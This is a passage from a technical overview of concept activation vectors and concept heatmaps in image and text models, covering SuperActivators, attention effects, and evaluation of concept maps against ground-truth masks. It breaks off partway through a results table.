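In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) applied this to both text and images. They first centred and rescaled the vectors at each layer, so an average token scored about zero. Their maps show positive scores in red and negative ones in blue. Each concept has one colour scale for all the test examples that contain it, so its colours can be compared between examples.

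### Vectors for texts and vectors for tokens

Many text classifiers reduce the whole text to one vector before making a prediction. Some average the token vectors, and others use the vector of an extra token that collects information from the rest. A CAV trained on these whole-text vectors can differ from one trained on single tokens, even for the same concept.

Take the sentence "Thanks, the map helped" and the concept "gratitude". Suppose a layer has two channels, one that responds to words of thanks and one to words about help. A CAV trained on tokens that people marked as thanks might be (1, 0). A CAV trained on whole texts might be (0.8, 0.6), because grateful messages also mention help more often than other messages do.

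| Token | Activations | Score with token CAV | Score with text CAV |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Thanks | (4, 0) | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| the | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| map | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| helped | (0, 4) | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Average (whole text) | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The text CAV is reasonable for deciding whether a message is grateful, since "helped" is a useful clue, but its map is misleading because it colours "helped" almost as strongly as "Thanks". Fong and Vedaldi's vector for "dog" had the same problem when they learned it from whole-image labels.

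Whole texts and tokens are also scored on different scales, so a cutoff chosen for whole texts doesn't work for tokens. Ten more neutral words would lower the score of the whole text from 1.4 to 0.4 but leave the score of "Thanks" at 3.2.

When a text's score comes from an average over its tokens, it can be split exactly among them. A score from a summary token can't be split this way. Summary token vectors also occupy a different part of the activation space from ordinary token vectors, so Goldberg and colleagues train separate concept vectors for the two kinds.

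The text models have no summary token, so the average of the token vectors takes its place. Averaging the token scores is nearly the same as scoring this average vector, so any difference in accuracy should come mainly from the CAV. A CAV works best on the kind of vector it was trained on. With the language model Llama, the CAV trained on averages was better at recognising which texts contained a concept on all three main text datasets, by 4 to 7 points on a 100-point scale.

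### Concept scores for a single text

The per-example scores for images also work for text, because their formulas use only an activation vector, a CAV and a class output. Suppose a classifier computes a "positive message" logit from the average vector with weights of 2 and 1. The example's logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and its conceptual sensitivity to the text CAV is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. With a zero baseline, the displacement along the CAV is 1.4, and the integrated conceptual sensitivity is 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08.

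Dividing this score among the words gives 1.76 to "Thanks" and 1.32 to "helped". As in the four-position example, each word's share is proportional to its value in the concept map.

Research on abusive language has used scores for whole texts. *Towards procedural fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkir and colleagues, 2022) examines how a toxic-language classifier uses sentiment. Goldberg and colleagues cite it as an example of scoring a text through its summary token. Such a score applies to one message but doesn't show which words produced it.

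### How attention moves evidence between tokens

In each transformer layer, components called attention heads add information from other tokens to each token's vector. The vector also keeps its existing information, so in the middle layers it represents a mixture of the token's own content and its surroundings.

Goldberg and colleagues analyse a simplified head that deals with only one concept. If $s_i$ is the concept score of token $i$, the head changes it to

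$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij} s_j$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the head's output. The shares add up to 1. They are proportional to $e^{\gamma s_i s_j}$, so tokens with high scores attend mostly to other tokens with high scores, and $\gamma$ controls how strong this preference is.

Suppose four tokens have scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. After one application of the head, the scores are 3.75, 1.58, 0.50 and 0.50. The last two tokens showed no sign of the concept before, but they now have positive scores that come entirely from the other two. A map drawn at this layer would colour them faintly.

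In models that process text from left to right, such as Llama, each token's vector can reflect only that token and earlier ones. In "Great, another delay", the vector for "Great" can't reflect the complaint that follows, so the word may look joyful on the map. The vector for "delay" can reflect the whole phrase.

Transformers mix information between patches, which is one reason most maps in this line of work come from convolutional networks. Elisha and colleagues leave transformer maps to later research because, they write, vision transformers lack an inherent spatial correspondence. To build a CAV for a transformer, they average the intermediate-layer vectors of the patches that overlap a segmented region. Those vectors already contain information from outside the region, so the CAV may include some of the background. Visual-TCAV, by De Santis and colleagues, requires feature maps, so it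 doesn't cover transformers in its current form.

Position isn't lost completely, because each token also keeps its own content. Goldberg and colleagues compared token maps with marked regions using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a map covers most of the region and little else. Projected maps from Llama reached 0.97 on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images that each contain one coloured shape, and 0.65 on photographs of everyday scenes.

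### Overlapping scores inside and outside the concept

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* examines how well token scores separate tokens that show a concept from tokens that don't. The study used three models: CLIP for images, Qwen3-Embedding-4B for text, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct for both. The main datasets were:

- COCO, with 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes
- Pascal, with 4,503 photographs labelled for objects and their parts
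- OpenSurfaces, with 3,578 photographs labelled for materials such as wood and glass
- PERSUADE, with 8,868 student essays labelled for counterclaims and rebuttals
- El Capitan, with 2,232 customer reviews of an Apple operating system, labelled by topic
- GoEmotions, with 5,427 Reddit comments labelled by emotion.

For each concept, Goldberg and colleagues compared the scores of tokens inside the labelled regions with scores from examples that didn't contain the concept. They excluded the background of images that contained it, because attention could have carried information about the concept there.

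Scores for tokens within a concept overlapped heavily with scores for tokens unrelated to it. In OpenSurfaces, the share of in-concept tokens that scored above 98% of the unrelated tokens rose with depth and levelled off in the middle layers, at about 40% on average. Separation was generally weaker in text.

A person looking at a heatmap faces an even harder comparison, because they want to distinguish the dog from the grass beside it, and attention may have passed some of the dog's score to the grass.

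Coarse labels probably explain part of the overlap. In one comment from GoEmotions, the marked span for gratitude is "I didn't know that, thank you for teaching me something today!" Only a few of its 11 words express thanks, so a good gratitude vector should give low scores to most of the others. Similarly, a good car vector should give a low score to a plain patch in the middle of a car door. Some low scores inside a labelled region may therefore be correct, although Goldberg and colleagues treat them as noise in the activations.

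### Relying on the highest score

Most in-concept scores were unremarkable, but a few were extremely high. Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens with these extremely high scores SuperActivators. They detect a concept by checking whether the highest token score in the image or text exceeds a cutoff, which they choose for each concept on separate validation data.

The table gives F1 scores for four methods of identifying which examples contain a concept. All results are for Llama, with CAVs from linear classifiers. "Whole-example vector" means the summary token for images and the average vector for text. "Asking the model" means asking Llama in words whether an example contains the concept.

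| Dataset | Average token score | Whole-example vector | Asking the model | Highest token score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COCO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The highest-score rule came first in 47 of 48 comparisons on these six datasets, across all the models and ways of building a concept vector. The largest gain over the next best method was 14 points, on COCO.

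The rule did not do as well on sarcasm, leading in only one of eight comparisons on iSarcasm, a dataset of sarcastic tweets and literal rewrites. Goldberg and colleagues suspect artifacts in the data. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the final version of every literal post, while each sarcastic post contained a tweet by a person, so a general difference in style could have separated them. Sarcasm may also depend more on the whole sentence than on any one word.

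### Why the cutoff has to be so high

Goldberg and colleagues then varied the cutoff so that different percentages of in-concept tokens scored above it, and measured detection at each setting. Accuracy typically peaked when only the top 5 to 10% of in-concept tokens passed. Lower cutoffs let in more in-concept tokens but also more unrelated ones, and accuracy fell.

The best percentage varied between concepts and layers, but at every layer it was 30% or less for most concepts. A fixed value of 10% beat the best alternative on seven of the eight datasets, including the two synthetic ones. On PERSUADE, it lowered F1 from 0.64 to 0.52, slightly below the 0.55 of the whole-example vector. But the percentage made little difference for concept vectors from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active features.

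Goldberg and colleagues conclude that the reliable evidence lies in the extreme tail. The results support this well for deciding whether a concept is present. They don't establish that the remaining scores contain no information, because the highest-score rule would need a strict cutoff even if those scores were informative. If 2% of concept-free patches exceed the cutoff, a 256-patch image without the concept will contain about five of them on average. If the patches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in such an image is over 99%, and it is still 23% with a cutoff that only 0.1% of concept-free patches exceed.

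The plain average of all token scores reached 0.67 on COCO and 0.71 on Pascal, so the scores below the tail contain some signal. A rule that combined many moderate scores could still use that signal.

### Where the extreme scores come from

The simplified attention head suggests how the tail develops. In the example with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, applying the head once widened the gap between the top two tokens by 8.6% and the gap between 1 and 0 by 7.9%. Goldberg and colleagues prove that such a head widens every gap. It widens the gaps near the top faster when the scores, weighted by attention, have a long upper tail. Over many layers, the scores of a few tokens move further above the rest.

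The process eventually reverses in relative terms. As the top score grows, every token with a positive score attends almost entirely to the top token and receives almost the same addition, so the ratios between the positive scores approach 1. Real models appear to stop before this happens.

There is some evidence that the explanation applies to trained models. In each model, every concept had at least one attention head with the required properties, and the median was six. In tests on COCO and GoEmotions, the gap between the top 5% of tokens and the middle of the distribution shrank more when these heads were removed first than when heads were removed in random order, for 80 of 83 pairs of concept and model.

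However, the equation doesn't account for whether a token shows the concept, so a token that starts with a high score by mistake would also end up with an extreme one. The theory explains why a few scores become extreme, but the evidence that those scores are trustworthy comes from the detection tests. Goldberg and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain how the initial long tail arises.

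### Attribution maps for a concept in a transformer

Goldberg and colleagues also traced concepts back to the input with nine attribution methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. Each method attributes the average similarity between the token vectors and a target vector to the input. The results are concept maps, despite the name "attribution", because no class output is involved.

The usual target is the CAV, which is the same for every example. A proposed alternative is a local target, the average vector of the SuperActivators in the example itself. In a photograph of a person in a kitchen, the LIME map for the CAV spread to jars and pans, while the map for the local target concentrated on the person.

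The local target matched or improved the F1 score against marked regions in 96% of comparisons on the six main datasets, though many gains were small. It also did better in tests that added or removed the highlighted tokens. Those tests measure similarity to the target, so if each map was judged by its own target, the results are not strictly comparable.

The table compares the attribution maps with simple projection, an important baseline. It gives F1 scores against marked regions for Llama, again with CAVs from linear classifiers. For the attribution maps, it shows the best result among the nine methods, which favours them somewhat.

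| Dataset | Projection onto the CAV | Best attribution map, CAV as target | Best attribution map, local target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COCO | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Pascal | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| PERSUADE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| El Capitan | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GoEmotions | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Projection did best on COCO and GoEmotions, and attribution did best on the other four, by a wide margin for materials. An analyst with some marked examples should therefore try both.

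The local target is a poor replacement for the CAV in projection. Projecting COCO image patches onto the local target instead of the CAV lowered F1 from 0.65 to 0.50. This is probably because the average of a few patches also contains their incidental content, such as the colour of one person's shirt, so it matches similar patches better than the rest of the person.

All these comparisons used examples that contained the concept and had at least one SuperActivator, so they don't show what the maps look like when the concept is absent, which is when a heatmap can be most misleading.

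### Marked spans are scarce in text

Concept maps are harder to check for text than for images. Several image datasets include object outlines, and Net2Vec, concept localization maps and artifact heatmaps were all tested against known regions in images. Goldberg and colleagues note that most public text datasets label only the whole sentence, tweet or comment.

Their own text datasets partly reflect this shortage. PERSUADE has spans marked by people, and El Capitan has labels for whole sentences. For GoEmotions and iSarcasm, they had GPT-4o write neutral text around the original comment or tweet and treated the original as the span. A vector's success at finding these spans could come partly from differences between human and GPT-4o writing, rather than from the emotion or sarcasm.

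Long spans also lower the scores of precise maps. A map that coloured only "thank you" in the 11-word gratitude comment would cover 2 of the 11 marked words and get an F1 of 0.31, although most readers would consider it accurate. The low scores for text therefore reflect both errors in the maps and coarse labels.

### Reading a full heatmap

In one COCO photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the heatmaps for "animal" and "person" highlighted the same region, though no person was there. Only "animal" had scores above its SuperActivator cutoff. To decide whether a concept is present, an analyst should therefore compare its highest score with a cutoff calibrated on other examples, rather than rely on the heatmap's colours alone.

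A highlighted patch is less likely to contain the concept when the concept is rare. Suppose 40% of patches that contain the concept and 2% of other patches exceed a cutoff, as in OpenSurfaces. If the concept covers 10% of all patches, about 69% of the highlighted patches will be correct. If it covers 1%, only about 17% will be correct.

A pale patch is weak evidence that the concept is absent, since many patches inside a labelled region score no higher than the background. Showing only the SuperActivators removes most false highlights but can't outline an object, because most examples had at most one SuperActivator for every five in-concept tokens. Once the SuperActivators have established that the concept is present, the full map is more useful for judging its extent, as the F1 of 0.65 on COCO suggests.

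For text, the analyst can also check whether a highlighted word produced its own score by replacing the earlier words with neutral ones and recalculating. If the score of "helped" drops sharply when "Thanks" is replaced, much of that score came from "Thanks".

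## Checking concept maps against known locations

The most direct way to check a concept map is to compare it with a ground-truth mask, which marks the pixels or words where the concept is. People can draw masks by hand, or researchers can insert an object into an image so that they know exactly which pixels it covers.

Concept maps have located inserted marks fairly well, but bird parts barely better than chance. The scores depend heavily on the measure. A low score can also mean that the network detects the concept somewhere other than where a person would mark it.

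### Overlap between a map and a mask

Most measures need a map that only says yes or no at each position, so the analyst picks a cutoff and marks every position above it. Let $P$ be the marked positions and $G$ the positions inside the mask. The three standard measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

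where the vertical bars count positions. Precision is the share of the marked positions that are correct, and recall is the share of the mask that the map finds. A map can reach a precision of 1 by marking a single correct position, and a recall of 1 by marking the whole image. Intersection over union (IoU) is high only when both precision and recall are high.

Goldberg and colleagues scored token maps with F1, which combines precision and recall differently than IoU does. For any one map, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it is higher than IoU unless both are 0 or 1. An F1 of 0.65 corresponds to an IoU of 0.48.

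All of these measures depend on the cutoff. On Visual-TCAV's scale, the "striped" map in the four-position example was 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 0. If the mask covers positions 2 and 3, a cutoff of 0.2 gives an IoU of 0.67, a cutoff of 0.4 gives 1, and a cutoff of 0.6 gives 0.5.

Soft IoU avoids the cutoff by using the values of the map directly:

$$\text{soft IoU} = \frac{\sum_p \hat{M}(p)\,G(p)}{\sum_p \big[\hat{M}(p) + G(p) - \hat{M}(p)\,G(p)\big]}$$

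Here $G(p)$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. In the example, the numerator is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the denominator is 1.75 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.25, so the soft IoU is 0.67. The disadvantage of soft IoU is that it mixes location with strength. A map with a value of 0.45 everywhere inside the mask and 0 everywhere else has a soft IoU of only 0.45, although it is in exactly the right place.

The grid also limits the score. Suppose a 40 × 40 pixel object touches four grid squares of 32 × 32 pixels each. A map that marks exactly those four squares covers 4,096 pixels, of which 1,600 belong to the object, so its IoU is 0.39. Shrinking the mask to the size of the grid before comparing removes this penalty, but the score then doesn't measure how well the map follows fine outlines.

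### A correct map with a low score

In the earlier example, a detector responds only to the border of a square object. The object covers 10 × 10 positions in the middle of a 20 × 20 grid, and the person who drew the mask filled in the whole square. The table compares a map of the border with three other maps.

| Map | Positions marked | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Border only | 36 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
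| Full square, four positions too far right | 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Centred square of 14 × 14 | 196 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Whole image | 400 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The border-only map is the only correct one, because it shows what the network responds to. But its IoU is lower than that of a misplaced square, and much lower than that of a blob that spills over on every side.

Precision is more informative than IoU in this case. A precision of 1 with a recall of 0.36 shows that the map stays inside the object and covers only part of it, whereas an IoU of 0.36 could also come from a map in the wrong place.

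### Other measures

The share of relevance inside the mask is the sum of the map's values inside the mask divided by the sum of all its values. It works like precision, except that strong positions count for more and it needs no cutoff. The border-only map would score 100%, and so would a map with a single bright pixel inside the object, because the measure does not penalize a map for missing parts of the mask. The score also depends on the size of the mask, since a uniform map scores 60% if the mask covers 60% of the image.

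Some datasets mark only a point, such as the centre of a bird's beak. An analyst can then measure the distance from the map's highest value to that point, or check whether the point falls inside the region the map highlights. Points take much less work to collect than outlines, but they don't show size or shape. The border-only map would fail the second check because its centre is empty, while the misplaced square in the table would pass.

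None of these measures covers images without the concept, for which the correct map is blank. For those images, the usual measure is the map's average value, which should be close to zero. A method that always produced blank maps would score perfectly, so this measure only makes sense alongside one that uses images with the concept.

### Shapes on artificial images

In 2020, Lucieri and colleagues compared occlusion and gradient maps on artificial images from the Simple Concept DataBase (SCDB), a dataset they built for the purpose. It has 7,500 images for training and testing the network, plus 6,000 for training the concept classifiers. Certain combinations of small shapes determine an image's class. For example, a hexagon with a star indicates the first class, and a pentagon with a tripod indicates the second. Two of the ten concepts, crosses and lines, appear at random and are unrelated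 to the class.

Lucieri and colleagues turned each map into a yes-or-no map by keeping the top 2% of its pixels. The best results came from SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex of the three networks. Averaged over the ten concepts, the occlusion maps had a recall of 68%, compared with 38% and 36% for the two gradient versions. Most of the concepts that mattered for the class had a recall above 80% with occlusion. The gradient maps still did far better than chance, since marking a random 2% of the pixels would give an average recall of 2%.

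The highest IoU was only 26%, also for occlusion. Lucieri and colleagues call IoU an imperfect measure here because the gradient maps are sparse and the occlusion maps are coarse. Two features of the test also lower it. The first is that each map marks a fixed 2% of the image. If a single image had a recall of 68% and an IoU of 26%, its mask would cover about 0.9% of the image and the precision would be about 30%. More than half of the marked pixels would have to fall outside that mask, so even a perfectly placed map couldn't have an IoU above 44%.

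The circular masks have a similar effect. Each mask is the smallest circle that encloses the shape. An equilateral triangle fills 41% of its circle and a regular five-pointed star about 36%, so a map that matched the star exactly would get an IoU of about 0.36.

All the maps improved with the complexity of the network, but the concept classifiers, which detect whether a shape is present, became less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 86% for VGG16 to 81% for ResNet50 and 73% for SE-ResNeXt-50. Lucieri and colleagues write that the accuracies indicate better concept representations in complex networks, but the figures show the opposite.

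The cutoff marks 2% of every image, even when the concept is absent. The test used only images that contained the concept, so the published scores don't reflect false positives on images without it.

### Letter tags

De Santis and colleagues tested Visual-TCAV's maps on images with and without the concept. They tagged every training image with a letter in a coloured square, using "C" for cucumbers, "T" for taxis and "Z" for zebras, and trained a small network to distinguish the three classes. The size and position of the square were random, so the network couldn't learn to expect it in one place.

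For each tag, De Santis and colleagues drew maps for 200 images with the tag and 200 images of the same class without it. They did this at the last three convolutional layers, which had grids of 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7. The program that inserted the tags supplied the masks, which they shrank to the size of each grid.

They also compared four ways of scaling the maps. The standard method sets the top and bottom of the scale from the example pictures, summarising each picture's map by its contraharmonic mean. Two variants use the maximum or the ordinary mean instead. The fourth scales each map between its own lowest and highest values, without using the example pictures. The table gives averages over the three layers.

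| Scaling | Soft IoU, "C" | Soft IoU, "T" | Average value without tag, "C" | Average value without tag, "T" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contraharmonic mean | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Maximum | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Each image separately | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Scaling each image separately makes the "C" maps bright even in images without the tag, where there is nothing to find. Their average value in these images was 0.44, nearly half the maximum, compared with 0.003 with the standard scaling. On a 14 × 14 grid, an average of 0.003 is equivalent to about one false position at full strength in every two images. If only images with the tag are tested, separate scaling looks almost as good as the standard method, and it was even slightly better for "C" on another measure, which gives equal weight to errors inside and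 outside the mask.

The ordinary mean did worst on images with the tag because a tag fills only a small part of the picture. The background pulls the mean down, which lowers the top of the scale and makes weak responses look strong. Using the maximum makes the scale stricter, and De Santis and colleagues consider it a reasonable alternative to the standard method.

A soft IoU of about 0.45 is hard to judge by itself because it could come from maps that cover the right area at less than full strength, or from maps that are strong but extend beyond it. The averages also combine results from a 28 × 28 grid and a 7 × 7 grid, and a small tag may cover only one or two positions on the 7 × 7 grid.

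For the "Z" tag, the soft IoU was 0 with all three scales based on example pictures, and 0.0003 with separate scaling. The network had apparently never learned this tag. It classified any image without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not a "Z" was present. De Santis and colleagues therefore exclude "Z" when comparing the scales and describe its scores as near random chance. The scores are more consistent with blank maps than random ones, since a random map would overlap the tag at least sometimes.

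A blank map makes sense if the network identifies zebras by the absence of the other two tags, because an absence has no location in the image. The vector for "Z" may also represent that absence, since De Santis and colleagues trained it to separate images with a "Z" from images with a "C" or a "T".

### Timestamps and microscope circles

The 2025 tests by Pahde and colleagues are closer to practical use because they used medical images and two common networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. The researchers added the timestamp to images from digestive tract examinations and the microscope-like circle to photographs of melanomas. In each dataset, they marked only images of one class, which encouraged the network to rely on the mark.

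For their LRP heatmaps, they measured both the share of relevance inside the mask and the IoU after converting the heatmap to a binary map. The best layer differed between the two marks. A low score at one layer is therefore weak evidence against a method, because the same method may work well a few layers earlier or later. An analyst can use some images with known locations to choose the layer, but should then measure accuracy on other images, because choosing the layer on the test images would make the method look better than it is.

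The circle's hollow heatmaps lowered its IoU but not necessarily its share of relevance. Pahde and colleagues point out that only IoU counts the areas a heatmap leaves out.

Whether a hollow heatmap is a problem depends on what the heatmap is for. If the network uses only the border, a mask of the border may be enough to train it to ignore the circle. Cutting out the circle to paste it into other images requires the full area, and so does making masks to train a different network.

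### Parts of birds

Concept maps are harder to check on natural photographs. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) used about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 112 concepts such as "white throat" and "hooked seabird beak". The dataset has no outlines for these concepts, but it gives the centre of 12 body parts in each picture.

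Aysel and colleagues tested a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which projects an image's pooled activations onto a set of CAVs and predicts the class only from the resulting concept scores. To see where each score came from, they projected the activations at each grid position onto that concept's CAV, as in the projected maps described earlier, and enlarged the result to the size of the photograph.

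Aysel and colleagues' concept location metric (CLM) checks whether the centre of the correct body part falls within the most active region of the map, but doesn't measure the distance to the part. Lucieri and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their concept localization maps.

The size of the region can be set. The table gives the results for the concepts that contributed most to each prediction, along with the result expected from a randomly placed region of the same size.

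| Share of the image in the region | Random region | Most important concept | Five most important concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One twelfth | 8% | 13% | 13% |
| One quarter | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| One half | 50% | 59% | 54% |

The maps were only slightly better than random regions, and even this advantage may have little to do with the concepts. Most birds are probably near the middle of the photograph, so a region always placed there would also contain more body parts than a random one.

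In one case, the map for "grey leg" covered the bird's whole body. In another, the map for "blue crown" marked an area around the leg. One possible reason is that the vectors represent the kind of bird that usually has grey legs or a blue crown, because the concept examples were whole photographs.

The test makes the maps look worse than they are because the metric covers all the top-ranked concepts, including those that aren't in the photograph. According to the dataset's labels, the most important concept was present in only 49% of the test images. For an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the model ranked "white throat" first. A map has no correct place to mark "white throat" on this bird, but the metric counts an error unless the marked region contains the throat.

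But absent concepts don't explain most of the failures. Aysel and colleagues also ranked the concepts by their scores, ignoring how much the model used them. The top concept was then present in 84% of the images, but the smallest region contained the right body part only 15% of the time. A region covering a quarter of the image contained it 39% of the time.

Some of the other errors may come from how concepts were matched to body parts. Aysel and colleagues themselves matched 89 of the concepts to the 12 parts and left out the rest, such as overall size and colour. They describe the locations as a best guess. For instance, the centre of a wing may be some distance from its stripes. They acknowledge that the model wasn't designed to produce maps, and that it is debatable whether weighting the feature maps captures a concept's location properly.

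These results are strong evidence against assuming that a projected map will find a small part of an object, but weaker evidence against projection in general, since De Santis and colleagues' maps of the letter tags also used projection. The tags were easy to separate from the rest of the picture because they appeared in random places on different backgrounds, whereas a beak almost always appears with the rest of the bird.

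### Object outlines and ConEx

Elisha and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for ConEx on a segmentation test using ImageNet-Segmentation, a dataset in which people outlined whole objects. The test measured whether the map for a photograph of a hornbill covers the hornbill, so it did not check the accuracy of maps for individual concepts, such as whether the map for "yellow beak" covers the beak.

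The methods in the comparison produce one heatmap per prediction, so the test presumably used ConEx's final class heatmap, which combines the importance maps of all the concepts for a class. A good score for this map gives little information about the individual concepts. For example, swapping the names "yellow beak" and "black wings" would not change the combined heatmap or its score.

ConEx also has an advantage on this test because it selects concepts partly by how well they cover the object, requiring an average IoU of at least 20% between their combined regions and the object. A heatmap built from such concepts is likely to cover the object well.

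An accurate class heatmap doesn't always cover the object. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, the heatmap should mark the snow, and it would get a low score for not covering the dog.

### When a mismatch counts against the method

People often use these tests to argue that a mapping method doesn't work. The argument has three steps:

1. A correct concept map matches the mask that a person drew.
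2. This map doesn't match the mask.
3. Therefore, the map is incorrect and the method has failed.

A correct concept map doesn't always match the mask. The map shows where the network detects the concept, which may not be where the person who drew the mask saw it. Comparing the map with the mask can't establish whether the two places are the same.

The "Z" tag is a counterexample. If the layer had no representation of the tag, a blank map with a soft IoU of 0 was correct. A map that marked the purple square perfectly would have been misleading because it would have shown a detection that never happened. The layer may still have represented the tag, since a network can represent something without using it. But the maps stayed blank even when each image had its own scale, so weak responses to the tag were probably not just falling below the cutoff.

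The microscope circle is a less clear case. The hollow heatmaps were correct if the networks responded only to the border, and wrong if the networks also used the interior but LRP missed it. The IoU is equally low either way, so an analyst needs the repainting test described earlier to tell which is true.

A mismatch can also come from the mask or the vector. The circles around the SCDB shapes were too large, and the points marked on the birds only approximated the concepts' locations. A vector that represents the wrong thing will produce a map in the wrong place even if the mapping method works.

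Comparing two methods on the same network, layer and vector is more informative, because any difference between the maps must then come from the methods. Lucieri and colleagues compared methods this way and found recall of 68% for one and 38% for the other. A method that draws large, smooth blobs still has an advantage when the masks are filled shapes, as the 14 × 14 square showed. But the gradient maps also marked the wrong shapes, which smoothness alone can't explain.

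A concept map can match the mask of a concept's known location even if the map doesn't depend on the concept. On a plain background, for example, a method that marks anything with sharp edges would find many of the right shapes without using the CAV. To check for this, an analyst can redraw the map with a random vector or the vector for a different concept. If the new map still matches the mask, the match doesn't depend on the concept.

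The analyst can also test the map without a human mask by covering the marked pixels and, separately, an equally large area elsewhere. If the map is right, covering the marked pixels should lower the concept score more. This test favours occlusion maps, which are also made by covering pixels, so a fair comparison with other maps needs a different way of altering the pixels, such as filling them with plausible background.

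## Whether the vector represents the concept or its usual context

Most photographs of cars also show roads. A CAV trained on them can represent cars, roads or a mixture, and the analyst will label it "car" in every case. A map drawn from a mixed vector marks the road as well as the car, and any score computed from that vector includes the road's effect.

In tests on ordinary photographs, CAVs often represented the concept's surroundings along with the concept, and the concept classifier's accuracy did not reveal this. Training on outlines of the concept reduces the problem but does not remove it.

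### Accurate classification without the concept

Suppose 90% of the car photographs and 10% of the others contain a road. A classifier that detects only roads is then 90% accurate at telling the car photographs from the others, and the analyst would probably conclude that the layer has learned "car".

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a classifier can be without any examples of the concept. They used a ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs and 148 object concepts from Broden, a collection of images in which people outlined the concepts. For each concept, they took three steps:

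1. Train a concept classifier on 50 photographs with the concept and 50 without it.
2. Run this classifier on more photographs without the concept, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Train a second classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary photographs without the concept.

On new photographs, the second classifier identified the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first and 50% by chance. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents its concept. The false positives also suggested that the first classifiers relied on surroundings, such as roads and buildings for "car" and the sky for "building".

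Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that much of an ordinary CAV's accuracy comes from features correlated with the concept. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while those for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

The cosine between the two vectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second step selects photographs that score highly along the first CAV. These photographs differ from ordinary ones in that direction whatever the CAV represents, so even a vector that represented only cars would tend to produce a similar second vector. The false positives can also share real features with the concept. Those for "dog" pointed to features of animals in general, which is a different problem from relying on the background.

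### Splitting the classifier's score by position

A map of the classifier's own score can show whether the background contributes to it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues divide the score among the grid positions:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{b}{N} + \sum_i v_i(p)\, F_i(p)$$

Here $N$ is the number of positions, $b$ is the classifier's intercept, and $v_i(p)$ is the weight of channel $i$ at position $p$. The values add up exactly to the classifier's score for the image.

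This is the projected map with an equal share of the intercept added at each position. In the four-position example, the projected values of 3, 4, 7 and 0 add up to 14. If the intercept is −12, each position receives −3, and the map becomes 0, 1, 4 and −3. The total is 2, so the classifier accepts the image as striped. Without the intercept, no position would appear to count against the concept.

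The maps of ordinary CAVs often marked the wheels and the road beneath them for "car", and an upper corner of the image for "building". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the corner indicates whether the sky is visible, and so whether the photograph was taken outdoors. In their explanation, the maps marked only the corner, rather than the whole sky, because convolutional networks pad the edges of an image with artificial values, so activations near the border carry information about their position. The corner pattern was much less common with pooled CAVs.

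The highest-scoring pictures would probably not have revealed this pattern, because a photograph of a building under a blue sky looks like a good example of "building". Still, a bright road on a map doesn't prove that the vector represents roads, because activations just below a car are computed from a patch of the image that may include the car. An analyst can check by making the map for a picture of a road without cars.

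### Training on outlines instead of labels

If outlines are available, the analyst can train the vector to match them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues apply a sigmoid to $\phi(p)$ at every position and adjust the weights until the result is close to 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. As in Net2Vec, the road beside the car is then a negative example. ConEx has a similar aim but segments its training regions automatically.

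The resulting vectors are called Segmentation-CAVs. For "car", they responded to shiny metal across the whole body, whereas ordinary CAVs responded to wheels and roads. A mixed version averages the two vectors.

To compare the vectors, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose measures of alignment, meaning how well a vector captures the intended concept. Hard accuracy is the classifier's accuracy after they replace the background of each test picture with a random image that lacks the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the map's positive values that falls inside the outline. The table gives results for pooled vectors trained on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without.

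| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
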